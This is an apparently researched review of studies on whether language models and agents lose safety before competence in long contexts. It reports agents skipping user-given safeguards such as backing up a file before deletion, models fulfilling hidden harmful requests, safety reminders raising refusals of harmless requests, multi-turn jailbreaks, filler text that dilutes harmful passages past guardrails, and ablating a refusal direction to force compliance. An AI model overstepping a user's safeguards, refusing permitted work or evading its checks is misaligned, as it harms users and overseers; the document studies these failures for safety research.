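The models may also be lenient about material that users supply. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested models on nine harmless-looking tasks involving harmful material. For each piece of material, GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses on an average of 3.2 of the nine tasks and Gemini 3 Pro on 3.5. The models did not have to piece together an aim in these tasks. The implied requests in Fu and colleagues' test likewise contain much of the information that the judge looks for, so a model could fail by restating what it was given. This could explain much of the 44-point shortfall measured without filler. It is less clear why models would become more lenient as unrelated books are added to the context.

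An independent check of the 300 implied requests found that 161 had at least one passage with a warning sign. A model could respond safely to those because of such a passage, without inferring the whole aim. Models may therefore infer and refuse harmful aims less often than the safety rates suggest.

### The effect of more reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can set how much effort goes into it. Fu and colleagues varied this setting on gpt-oss-120b. The table shows the model's safety rate on implied requests.

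| Reasoning effort | No filler | 64,000 tokens | Points lost | Log-odds lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% | 60 | 2.9 |
| Medium | 91% | 40% | 51 | 2.7 |
| High | 92% | 63% | 29 | 1.9 |

Going from medium to high reasoning effort raised safety by one point without filler and by 23 points at 64,000 tokens. More reasoning therefore reduced the decline in safety with length as well as raising safety overall, and it did so on both scales. Even at high effort, the model fulfilled more than a third of the harmful requests at the longest length.

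The low-effort row also shows one of the clearest safety gaps in the study. The model fulfilled 88% of the requests at 64,000 tokens, so it was able to do at least that many. Its ability had therefore fallen by at most 12 points, while its safety rate had fallen by 60. The high-effort results give no similar bound, and Fu and colleagues did not report the harmless control separately for each setting, so it is unknown whether extra reasoning closes the gap or only narrows it.

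They also classified the written reasoning of gpt-oss-20b on implied requests at 16,000 tokens. At low effort, 73% of responses were unsafe because the reasoning never identified the aim as harmful, and another 20% gave a warning but still complied. At high effort, those shares fell to 13% and 10%. Most of the improvement came from recognising harm more often. The drawback was longer reasoning, which averaged 3,884 characters at high effort, up from 311 at low effort.

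*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) was much less hopeful, concluding that thinking does not meaningfully improve safety decisions. Its experiments fixed a short opening of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. The model tended to stay with the refusal or compliance that the opening had set up. The two findings may be compatible, because a model can decide about an openly harmful request in its first few words but has to reason before it can recognize an implied aim. Fu and colleagues are cautious about the effort setting because it may also change the length of responses and the wording of refusals.

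### Reminders and extra safety training

A reminder worked better than extra reasoning. The researchers added a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's input, asking the model to consider whether the combined information could be harmful. With the reminder in place, they measured how many of 100 harmless requests on sensitive subjects the models refused at the same three lengths.

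| Model | Safety rate, without and with reminder | Harmless requests refused, without and with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 68%, 97% | 4.7%, 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20%, 76% | 3.3%, 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 99% | 2.3%, 13.3% |

In the hardest version at 64,000 tokens, the reminder raised the safety rate of gpt-oss-20b from 40% to 95%, removing nearly all of the loss from length, and raised GPT-4.1's rate from 13% to 67%. Safety prompts and warnings also had large effects in the experiments by Lu and colleagues and by Anil and colleagues, but neither group measured whether they led models to refuse more harmless requests. Here, such refusals rose noticeably in two of the three models, and GPT-5.2 refused nearly six times as many harmless requests as before.

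This reminder describes almost exactly the weakness the test was built to expose, so the result is a best case. The reminder's effect may also fade in longer inputs. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) used a fixed set of jailbreaks to compare safety prompts with methods that change a model's internal activations at every token. At short lengths, the prompts did about as well as the activation methods. As the context grew, models with a safety prompt became less safe than models with no prompt, while most of the activation methods kept working. Those were different attacks, so this finding doesn't contradict the figures above, but those figures may not hold at several hundred thousand tokens.

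Fu and colleagues also tested two reasoning models with extra safety training, one using a method called SafePath and the other using STAR-1, a set of about a thousand safety examples. This training also made the models refuse harmless requests more often.

### Other requests, and the lack of a replication

The pattern doesn't depend on which 100 requests were used. With all 520 requests in AdvBench, three models averaged 81% safety on implied requests without filler, 57% at 16,000 tokens and 47% at 64,000. On stated requests, they stayed above 97%. The pattern also held when a different model prepared the implied requests. In that test, gpt-oss-20b's safety fell from 86% to 51%, compared with 89% to 48% in the original test.

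Even for the same model and design, the estimated decline in safety can roughly double depending on which requests are used. When the test used 100 requests from HarmBench, gpt-oss-120b fell from 94% to 69% on implied requests, a loss of 25 points, about half its loss on AdvBench. The smaller model lost 30 points on HarmBench and 41 on AdvBench.

The same team ran all of these checks. Fu and colleagues first published the study as *Is Reasoning Capability Enough for Safety in Long-Context Language Models?* in February 2026. According to SoS-VO's *Research Team Status*, a progress report on the project, they ran the harmless control and the comparison of judges as additional experiments while also revising the paper in response to reviewers' comments. No other group appears to have repeated the experiment.

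The closest independent evidence comes from a test by Ghorbanpour and Fraser, in which small models missed more harmful sentences in longer lists and found explicit abuse more consistently than implicit abuse. Both results fit the pattern, but each implicit insult was contained in a single sentence, and the models only had to label it. It is still unknown whether a different team, with its own requests and a harder harmless task, would find the same gap at 64,000 tokens.

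## Do agents lose their safety or their competence first?

Agents often keep completing tasks after they stop following a safety rule given earlier in the conversation. In the best comparison from 2026, 6,000 tokens of harmless chat raised the share of tasks that GPT-5.5 completed unsafely from 1% to 12%, while its overall completion rate fell by less than three percentage points. Agents do not consistently stop refusing harmful tasks before they lose competence. With 200,000 tokens of padding, one model refused more often and another less often, and both lost at least half of their ability to do harmless tasks.

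### How an agent's context fills up

An agent's context grows with every step because the software adds each tool result to it. The model then rereads the whole context. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) also lists stored memories among the things that build up.

Tool descriptions alone can take up a lot of context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave agents 20 extra tool descriptions, and the average context at the fifth turn grew from 2,639 to 12,623 tokens. A turn here is one user message and the agent's response.

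Mistakes also lengthen the context, because the failed command, its error message and the agent's attempts to diagnose it all stay there. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that failed runs usually had longer contexts than successful ones. Success rates could therefore fall as context grows even if length did no harm. But on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, one Gemma model averaged more tokens in successful runs (82,200) than in failed ones (72,300).

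Agents also break down for reasons that seem to have little to do with length. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a simulated vending-machine business in which runs exceeded 20 million tokens. Every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered, and these failures were not clearly related to how full the context window was.

Comparisons that keep the task fixed are more informative. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites tests of web agents in which success fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task was placed in a longer history. The agents mostly lost track of the goal and repeated themselves, although the information they needed was still in the context. Any study of agent safety at long context lengths therefore has to account for a loss of competence that may be very large.

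### Harmful and harmless tasks with the same padding

Hadeliya and colleagues did allow for it. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark in which an agent carries out multi-step jobs with simulated tools, such as a fake search engine or social media account. Its public test set has 44 harmful tasks in eight categories, including fraud and disinformation, and the benchmark also has harmless versions. Each task comes in four wordings, and the researchers mainly used the easiest, which spells out the steps and names the first tool to call. Difficulty with planning was therefore unlikely to make agents fail.

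A rubric gives each run a completion score between 0 and 1, with partial credit. The main runs put random tokens after the task description.

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | About 5% to 40% | Fell to about a third | 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80% to 10% or 40% | Fell sharply after 50,000 tokens | Fell to zero |
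| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the limit | Rose, then returned to its starting level | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Low, with a slight fall | Stable to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond |

The changes are measured from no padding to 200,000 tokens of padding, or to 150,000 for GPT-5. The DeepSeek figure is a little odd because the paper lists that model's context window as only 128,000 tokens. Grok has two figures because the paper's abstract and results section conflict. The abstract gives a refusal rate of about 10% with 200,000 tokens of padding, while the results section describes the rate as half its starting value, which would be about 40%.

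Grok's refusals began to fall after about 5,000 tokens, well before its performance on harmless tasks collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. Safety therefore seems to have weakened first in this model. But its score on harmful tasks stayed close to its starting level until the collapse, so it refused less often without completing noticeably more of the harmful work.

Hadeliya and colleagues suspected that GPT-4.1-nano's new refusals came from something other than safety training. The model's score on harmless tasks halved, while its score on harmful tasks fell to about a third. If it had started declining both kinds of task equally often, both scores should have fallen by about the same factor. Extra refusals confined to harmful tasks would produce roughly the observed result, because the non-refusal rate dropped from 95% to 60%, and 0.5 × 60/95 is 0.32. Some of the new refusals may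 therefore have been responses to harm, but the evidence is weak because the figures are rounded and the set of tasks is small.

DeepSeek's results come closest to showing a mild safety gap. Up to 50,000 tokens, it refused slightly less often and scored slightly higher on harmful tasks. The rise in score may be due to chance, and it had disappeared at the longest inputs.

The study provides the least evidence about GPT-5, the model that matters most for 2026. Its refusals didn't weaken in contexts of up to 150,000 tokens, which is encouraging. But the study didn't test it on harmless tasks at that length, so the results can't show whether it could still do the tasks it refused.

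### Why refusals alone are misleading here

An agent's refusal rate may change because the agent has lost ability, rather than because it has become more or less cautious, as with harmless questions about long texts. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast scored zero on harmless tasks. Whether it refused 10% or 40% of harmful tasks made little practical difference, because it could not have completed the others.

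The refusal rate can be confusing on its own. GPT-4.1-nano, for example, refused less with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000, while its competence kept falling. The model may have been failing in different ways at different lengths. That is a simpler explanation than the one refusals alone would suggest, which is that safety improved up to 200,000 tokens and then got worse.

Low harm scores can mislead in the same way. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, and paired each harmful task with a matching harmless one. Two configurations had harmful rates near zero. But when the reasoning effort was raised, fewer runs stopped and more never finished, on harmful and harmless tasks alike, so the paper doesn't treat those rates as evidence of greater safety.

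The timing of a refusal also matters for agents. An agent can search for information or contact a service before it refuses the rest of the task, and Hadeliya and colleagues' judge counted this as a refusal. They found that long contexts raised the share of these delayed refusals, especially in Grok 4 Fast, so its safety may have declined more than its refusal rate suggests.

Comparing refusal rates between their models is even riskier. GPT-5 often responded to harmful tasks by proposing a harmless alternative, as its safe-completion training encourages. The judge for the other three models missed these responses, so the researchers used a stronger judge with stricter instructions for GPT-5.

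### Refusals after tool calls

That study added all its padding at once, but in ordinary use an agent's context grows as it calls tools. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects refusals. They gave 11 models harmful requests paired with images, first with no tools and then with four, including zooming and text recognition. Every model refused less often with tools. The refusal rate fell by an average of 5.7 percentage points, with drops ranging from 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo.

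The researchers then looked only at the requests that a model had refused without tools. When the model called no tool, it still refused nearly all of them. It refused less often with one call, less often still with two, and least often with three or more.

A model's decision to help or refuse could determine how many tool calls it makes, which would produce this apparent decline with length. A model that decides at once to refuse has no reason to call a tool, while one that has decided to help may call several. Assigning the number of calls at random would settle the direction of causation.

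Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which repeating the original request and image just before the final answer cut non-refusals by 7.6% on average. The content of the tool results seems to matter less. The non-refusal rate was 34.2% when the zoom tool returned the original image and 34.0% when it worked normally.

Length can't be the whole explanation, either. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that much of the change in refusal was already present when a tool was visible to the model, before anyone told the model to act. Comparing a chatbot with an agent therefore changes both the setting and the length.

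Takehi and colleagues left task performance out of the study, saying it is hard to judge whether an answer to a harmful request is correct. They could have avoided that problem by asking harmless questions about similar images. Tools like these usually help models work with images, so capability may well have risen while refusals fell.

### Do prohibitions lapse before requirements?

Companies also set their own rules for their agents, such as never revealing a password. Safety training doesn't cover most of these rules, so the agent has only its context to rely on. Gamage ran 4,416 trials with 12 models to test how well they keep following such rules.

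Each trial was a scripted conversation about a fault in a web application. On the second turn, the agent read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three required it to begin every response with "STATUS:", end it with an audit tag, and include an incident number. The other five prohibited bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checked it against every rule.

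The headline result compares Mistral Large 3's compliance with prohibitions and requirements, using one rule of each kind. Its compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while its compliance with the incident-number requirement stayed at 100%. The next table averages all the rules of each kind for the four models with separate results for each rule.

| Model | Requirements, turn 5 to 25 | Prohibitions, turn 5 to 25 | Ban on bullet points alone |
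|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% to 100% | 95% to 71% | 73% to 20% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 82% to 78% | 92% to 79% | 60% to 10% |
| Nemotron 120B | 46% to 96% | 95% to 91% | 77% to 63% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% to 100% | 100% to 100% | 100% to 100% |

Gamage counts three of the four models as showing the pattern. On these averages, the pattern is clear in Mistral, modest in Qwen and very weak in Nemotron, where the main change was much better compliance with requirements. In Qwen and Nemotron, compliance with the other four prohibitions never fell below 90%. Qwen also followed the audit-tag requirement less than half the time at every depth, so models do not reliably follow every requirement.

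For the other eight models, Gamage recorded only whether the agent broke at least one rule. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini broke at least one in every trial at turn 5, so this measure could not show them getting worse. GPT-4.1's violation rate went up and down with no obvious trend.

### Were the rules equally hard?

Mistral was already at 100% on one rule and 73% on the other at turn 5, before the conversation had become long. These results suggest that the incident number and the ban on bullet points were not equally hard, as Gamage had labelled them. This casts doubt on Gamage's conclusion that the type of rule explains the difference.

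The incident-number rule was also easier to follow than the rule against bullets. An agent had to write the number only once, and the program accepted any five-digit number in the right format. A single bullet anywhere in a long summary broke the other rule. Models also tend to use bullets in technical summaries, whereas an incident number fits naturally in an incident report.

The agent's own earlier responses probably widen the difference. Each response with an incident number gives the model another example to copy, while a response without bullets contains no visible reminder of the ban. Once the agent breaks the ban, its bullets stay in context as examples too. Gamage accepts that the design can't distinguish this copying from a loss of attention to the policy.

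A fairer test would pair rules that models follow equally well at the start and that concern the same feature, such as "always use numbered lists" and "never use bullet points". The policy file combined both into one rule.

### The effect of tool descriptions

Gamage ran the same conversations with 20 extra descriptions of cloud-computing tools. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, Gamage also ran a control whose extra descriptions had a similar structure but covered only monitoring probes. If length alone caused the failures, both kinds of description should have caused about the same number. Gamage attributes 62% of the added failures in Gemini, and all of them in Llama, to the content of the cloud-tool descriptions.

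This is evidence that 10,000 tokens of one text can do more harm than 10,000 tokens of another, but the added failures were few. Llama broke at least one rule in 27% of trials with the cloud tools and 19% without them. With about 180 trials in each group, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. By turn 25, the extra descriptions made no difference to Llama, and Gemini did slightly better with them.

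Neither model was among the four with separate results for each rule, so the control doesn't explain why Mistral began to use bullet points. Mistral's compliance fell from 73% to 33% in the conversations without extra tools. With them, it started lower, at 50%, and reached the same 20% by turn 25.

It is unknown whether any of this applies to dangerous actions. Gamage argues that "never use bullet points" has the same structure as "never disclose internal hostnames", but a model may treat a rule about secrets as more important than a rule about formatting. The trials also don't show how capability changes as context grows. The agents answered a question about timestamps at the end of each trial, but Gamage used it only to check that the model could still reason.

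### Completing the task without the safeguard

Few agent studies report both safety and task success at different lengths. *AgentSys* (2026) does so for prompt injection, an attack that hides text in a tool's output to take control of the agent. It compares tasks that need up to three tool calls with tasks that need more. Because the tasks are different, difficulty changes along with length.

In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same. They wrote 103 scenarios involving files, email, finance and other everyday work. In one, the user asks the agent to back up a data file before deleting it. After a harmless conversation about topics such as Japanese literature and Bauhaus architecture, the user asks the agent to resume the task and delete the file. The agent should still make the backup, because the user never withdrew that instruction.

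The long conversations had about 6,000 tokens in 56 to 160 messages. In half of the runs, the user repeated the safety rule when resuming the task, and in the other half the agent had to recall it. A program checked whether the agent finished the task and whether it followed the rule. The table compares short and long histories for the runs in which the user did not repeat the rule.

| Model | Tasks completed, short to long | Tasks completed unsafely, short to long |
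|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% to 88.7% | 1.0% to 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.6% to 89.3% | 1.0% to 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 87.2% to 82.5% | 0.0% to 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.5% to 78.6% | 0.0% to 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 88.3% to 86.2% | 5.8% to 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 95.2% to 78.1% | 4.1% to 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.1% to 28.5% | 4.9% to 25.0% |

In all seven models, safety declined more than task completion, whether the decline is measured in percentage points, as a share of the starting score, by the growth in failures or in log-odds. For GPT-5.5, the log-odds of avoiding an unsafe completion fell by 2.6, while the log-odds of completing the task fell by 0.3. DeepSeek completed more tasks after the long conversation but became less safe. The difference for Qwen-3.6 is small enough that another set of scenarios might reverse it.

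In the short runs, the five larger models rarely left out the safeguard, even though the user was just as silent. So the agents that skipped it in the longer runs were not simply taking the user's silence as permission.

These results are the clearest evidence in this section that safety can fail first, but the test makes that outcome more likely. The user's message resuming the task states what to do, while the safety rule appears only thousands of tokens earlier. The agent therefore has to recall the rule to complete the task safely, but doesn't have to recall anything just to complete it. When the user repeated the rule, unsafe completions after the long conversation stayed below 3% in every model except Llama.

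The missing control is a harmless detail that the user also gives once, at the start, such as the name for an exported file. If agents forgot the file name as often as the backup, the problem would be ordinary context rot, which has worse consequences when the forgotten detail is a safeguard. If they remembered the file name but forgot the backup, the loss would be specific to safety.

The results also count against a broad reading of Gamage's conclusion. Every rule in these scenarios was a requirement to do something before a sensitive action. In Gamage's trials, an agent had to follow each requirement in every response, so its earlier responses served as reminders. The agents here did not need to mention the backup during a conversation about architecture.

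Shen and colleagues tried a general reminder on only one model, Qwen3.5-4B, and its unsafe completions fell only from 31% to 28%. Reminders had worked well when a model had to recognise a harmful request, but a model that has lost track of a specific instruction probably needs to be given that instruction again. The researchers built a system that stores each safety rule when the user gives it, restores the rule when a related task comes up, and checks every action before it takes effect. With this system, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions, and its safe completions rose from 76% to 94%.

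### When a shorter context is less safe

Many agents avoid very long contexts by compacting them, which means replacing old text with a summary or deleting it. Compaction can preserve competence well, and sometimes improved it in *You don't need long context*, but it can also remove the rules the agent was told to follow.

*Governance Decay* (2026) measured how often agents broke a policy after their software had compacted the conversation. Violations rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds. In a comparison of compaction methods, agents broke the policy 38% of the time when the software kept only the most recent text and 26% of the time when a language model wrote a summary. They never broke it when the software always kept the oldest turn, which contained the policy. The violation rate depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it.

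*The Horizon Gap* gives a plausible reason why agents could lose their safety first. If a summary is meant to keep whatever helps with the task, there is no reason to include a rule that hasn't come up yet. An agent could then keep nearly all its competence and lose its safeguards completely. This gap would appear in a plot of safety against the total length of the job, but not in a plot against context length, because summarizing has shortened the context by the time the agent breaks the rule.

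### Long conversations and persistent users

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

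The statement matters because OpenAI can observe far more long conversations than any outside researcher. But it included no rates, conversation lengths or comparison with capability. The Decoder later reported OpenAI's claim that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. Without a matching figure for short conversations, we can't tell how much reliability falls as conversations get longer. In May 2026, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further updates for cases where signs of risk emerge gradually.

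OpenAI's experience with agents suggests that safety and competence are hard to separate. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it reported that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. When it trained a model to remember them better, the model stayed aligned for longer. Remembering instructions is part of competence, so in this case making the model more competent also made it safer. Shen and colleagues' results fit this account, since their agents usually behaved safely once the user repeated the rule.

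A model's safeguards can also weaken over a long conversation because the user keeps pushing. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, compared single harmful prompts with conversations in which an attacker adapted to each response. Attack success against Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversations, but against Amazon's Nova Lite it fell by 35 points. The conversations averaged about five attacks each, so these differences reflect persistence and changes of tactic much more than the number of tokens.

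*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri et al., 2026) measured both safety and usefulness under this kind of pressure. GPT-5.6 Sol had an unsafe completion rate of 2% and completed 94% of harmless tasks, while Mistral Large 3 scored 58% and 61%. Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly as safe as GPT-5.6 Sol, at 4%, but completed only 72% of harmless tasks, so a safe agent is not always competent. These scores pool conversations that averaged 14.7 turns. The attacker often changed its requests in response to the agent, so a failure late in a conversation could come from the extra text or from a better attack. Researchers could separate the two by replaying the same attacker's messages with different amounts of harmless conversation between them and testing a harmless task at each length.

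## Why might refusal fail before ability does?

The explanation with the most evidence is dilution, in which the harmful part of the input receives a shrinking share of the model's attention as harmless text builds up. Two other explanations are that developers do most safety training on short inputs, and that a model uses up its reasoning on understanding a long input before it judges whether the input is harmful. Any of the three could weaken refusals in long contexts, but it is harder to explain why refusals should weaken more than other abilities, because almost no studies have compared judging harm with an equally difficult judgement unrelated to harm.

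### How harmless text hides a harmful passage

The best evidence for dilution comes from guardrails. *LongGuard* tested 13 of these classifiers, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting, for a total of 15 configurations. The researchers hid short safe and unsafe passages in Wikipedia text, varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words, and measured recall, the share of passages of each kind that a guardrail labels correctly. Between the shortest and longest inputs, average recall of unsafe text fell from 73% to 23%. Recall of safe text hardly changed. The paper's text reports a fall of 1.3 points, but the figures in its table average to a rise of 1.3.

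Lengthening an input with filler also makes the unsafe passage a smaller share of the text. To separate the effect of length from this dilution, the researchers filled other inputs entirely with copies of the unsafe passage. Recall then fell only from 85% to 68%, compared with a 51-point drop for the same set of guardrails when the filler was Wikipedia text. They conclude that most of the loss of recall in long inputs comes from dilution and less from length itself.

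In the control, copies of the passage also fill the start and end of the input, where guardrails find unsafe text most easily. In user prompts of about 16,000 words, recall was 31 points higher for passages at the edges than for passages further in. The control removes the effects of both position and dilution, so the difference between 18 and 51 points includes both.

Dilution follows from how attention works. When a language model processes a token, it gives weights to the tokens before it, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a harmful passage has *n* tokens, the filler has *h* tokens, and each harmful token gets *r* times the weight of a filler token. The passage's share of the attention is then:

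share = *nr* / (*nr* + *h*)

In an invented case, a harmful passage has *n* = 50 tokens, each with *r* = 100 times the attention weight of a filler token. The passage gets 83% of the attention when there are 1,000 tokens of filler, but 5% when there are 100,000. Its share falls only because there is more filler, since *r* is the same in both cases.

The researchers looked for this effect inside six of the guardrails. As the input grew 128-fold, attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of three to five. The score for the label "unsafe" dropped relative to the score for "safe", and the guardrails mislabeled more unsafe inputs. When copies of the passage filled the input, attention to it did not fall and the scores showed no general drop.

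Attention, scores and decisions still moved together after the researchers controlled for input length, with partial correlations between 0.56 and 0.83. But the 48 data points come from only six models, and the researchers acknowledge that the correlations don't prove causation. Their interventions are better evidence. On inputs of about 8,000 words or more, hiding everything except the unsafe passage raised recall from 48% to 70%. Keeping only an equal amount of random filler lowered it to 24%. The filler contained nothing unsafe, so some of the measured recall is probably false alarms.

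The researchers also tried a narrower intervention on attention heads, the hundreds of components in a model that each compute their own set of attention weights. They took the 5% of heads that most consistently picked out the unsafe passage and multiplied those heads' attention to it by eight. Recall rose by 6.4 points, while the same change to random heads had no effect. This shows that attention in the selected heads affects the decision, but strengthening it recovered less than a third as much recall as hiding the filler.

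The guardrails could still recognise most of the passages when given the text in small pieces. Splitting the inputs into 256-word pieces, and classifying an input as unsafe if any piece was unsafe, raised their average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 40 to 78 on the longest inputs. Splitting also increased false alarms. A version that set the piece size by input length wrongly flagged 29% of safe inputs, up from 17%.

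### Guardrails that call everything safe

As inputs grew longer, recall of unsafe text fell sharply while recall of safe text held steady. This may not mean that long inputs damage safety in particular, because a classifier that answers "safe" every time also scores 100% on safe text. The table compares the shortest and longest inputs.

| Guardrail | Unsafe recall | Safe recall | Average of the two |
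|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 84% to 69% | 81% to 80% | 82% to 74% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | 88% to 33% | 85% to 95% | 86% to 64% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% to 15% | 92% to 98% | 79% to 56% |
| ShieldGemma | 41% to 0% | 96% to 100% | 69% to 50% |
| WildGuard | 86% to 0% | 84% to 57% | 85% to 29% |
| All 15 configurations | 73% to 23% | 87% to 88% | 80% to 55% |

On the longest inputs, ShieldGemma classified everything as safe. The last column is a fairer measure, because a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% on it. The average fell from 80% to 55%, so the guardrails lost most of their ability to tell safe from unsafe text. WildGuard scored below 50% because about 40% of its outputs on the longest inputs were unreadable, and the researchers counted those as wrong.

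The same asymmetry would probably appear in a search for harmless sentences, such as ones about football. *LongGuard* doesn't include a task of detecting harmless text with the same filler and the same accuracy on short inputs, so it cannot show that unsafe text is harder to find in long inputs than other text.

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that comparison. It tested reward models, which grade other models' responses during training, by planting either factual errors or harmful phrases in responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Each flawed response had a paired version with a correct or harmless phrase in the same place. GPT-4o generally became worse at telling the two versions apart as the responses grew, and it did worse when the flaw was in the middle. The other model, a small classifier, was less sensitive to length.

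The paper describes this pattern for both kinds of flaw but doesn't test whether one declined faster. The two kinds also differed in difficulty, since GPT-4o wrote factual errors to fit each response while the harmful phrases came from a fixed list. The researchers added flaws in proportion to length, so a shrinking share of flawed text can't explain the decline.

### From classifiers to refusals

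Most of the guardrails are fine-tuned language models, so some of these results should carry over to chatbots. *LongGuard* compared six guardrails with the models they were fine-tuned from. The attention heads that attended most to the unsafe passage were largely the same before and after guardrail training, with a rank correlation of at least 0.74. The training mostly strengthened attention that was already there. Ordinary chat models also miss more harmful text as lists get longer, even though the three that Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested caught 70% to 98% of harmful sentences shown one at a time.

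Unlike a guardrail, which can overlook a harmful passage and carry on, a chatbot has to find a harmful request before it can fulfil it. Dilution that hides the request should therefore reduce compliance as well as refusal. It creates a safety gap only if a model needs a stronger signal to refuse a request than to carry it out. That is plausible, but these studies did not measure how much attention each requires.

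Related text also has opposite effects on guardrails and on the GPT-4o models. Guardrails detected unsafe passages about 2 to 4 points more often when the filler was on the same subject. But in the tests by Lu and colleagues, documents on the same subject made the GPT-4o models much less safe than unrelated ones did. If missed detection fully explained the loss of safety, the related documents should have made those models safer. They may have made a harmful answer easier to write, or made the request look more legitimate.

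### Recognising harm without refusing

A model may also recognise that a request is harmful but still fail to refuse it. Researchers can look for this in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in the activations. Removing the direction makes a model comply, and adding it makes the model refuse.

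Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, confirmed this in Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before it answers. Removing the direction raised the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut the share of harmless requests the model answered from 94% to 1%. They also found that, for harmful requests, the direction weakened steadily in the model's later layers as its reasoning on unrelated matters grew from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. They saw a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b, one of the models whose safety fell sharply in Fu and colleagues' tests.

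The signal barely changed for harmless requests, but these produce little refusal signal to begin with, so it could not have fallen much. The small change is therefore weak evidence for Zhao and colleagues' claim that the measure is specific to safety. Tracking a different internal signal over the same lengths, such as the one for which language to answer in, would show whether the refusal signal fades faster than others the model has to maintain.

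A model may continue to represent a request as harmful after it becomes less likely to refuse it. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) studied three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters during conversations in which an attacker works towards a harmful goal. As the conversations went on, the harmfulness of the goal became easier to detect from the models' activations. The signals related to refusal were less consistent and only weakly aligned with those for harmfulness.

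This pattern suggests that the models detected the harm but did not reliably act on it, though the attacker's later messages may also have been more openly harmful. Husieva and Alvarez defined their refusal signal by comparing successful attacks with failed ones, and an attack can fail for reasons other than refusal. Their results are also correlations, from conversations that changed in content as well as length. In a much smaller test, *ALTSTEER* found an internal refusal signal in 93.0% of harmful requests sent alone and 89.5% of those sent after one harmless exchange, so a little extra context had little effect on the signal.

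Recognition and refusal separate more clearly in an experiment that varied computation instead of length. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) examined models that pass their internal state through the same layers several times. After one pass, a simple classifier reading that state could already separate harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as at full depth, but the refusal direction had not yet settled. The model whose refusal direction had settled furthest after one pass also lost the least refusal behaviour when it ran fewer passes. The information was present early, but these models needed more computation to turn it into a refusal. It is unknown whether a long input interrupts the same process.

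Refusal may also be fragile because few parts of the model produce it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) found that safety often depends on a small subset of heads, and proposed a training method that spreads it across more of them. If long inputs dilute attention in those heads, few other heads can produce a refusal. But *LongGuard* found that attention to unsafe passages was concentrated in a few heads even before guardrail training, and neither paper shows that ordinary tasks depend on more heads than safety does.

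### Safety training on short inputs

Developers who train models to use long inputs don't always train them to be safe at those lengths. *From 128K to 4M* (2025) describes a recipe for extending the context window of an 8-billion-parameter model to as many as four million tokens. The recipe includes general instruction training but leaves safety alignment for future work. A model trained this way could learn to carry out tasks at lengths where its training included no examples of refusal.

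Huang and colleagues, who built LongSafetyBench, tested whether safety training on short texts is enough. They fine-tuned two small models on equal parts safety data and general long-context data, and varied only the safety data. Two of the four safety sets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, were existing collections of short conversations. The third was their own long safety data, averaging about 41,000 tokens, and the fourth had the same questions and answers without the long documents. The table shows how often each model chose the safe response on the benchmark.

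| Safety data in the mix | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| HH-RLHF (short) | 44.7% | 52.3% |
| BeaverTails (short) | 46.4% | 50.8% |
| Their own data, documents removed | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| Their own data, with documents | 54.5% | 63.7% |

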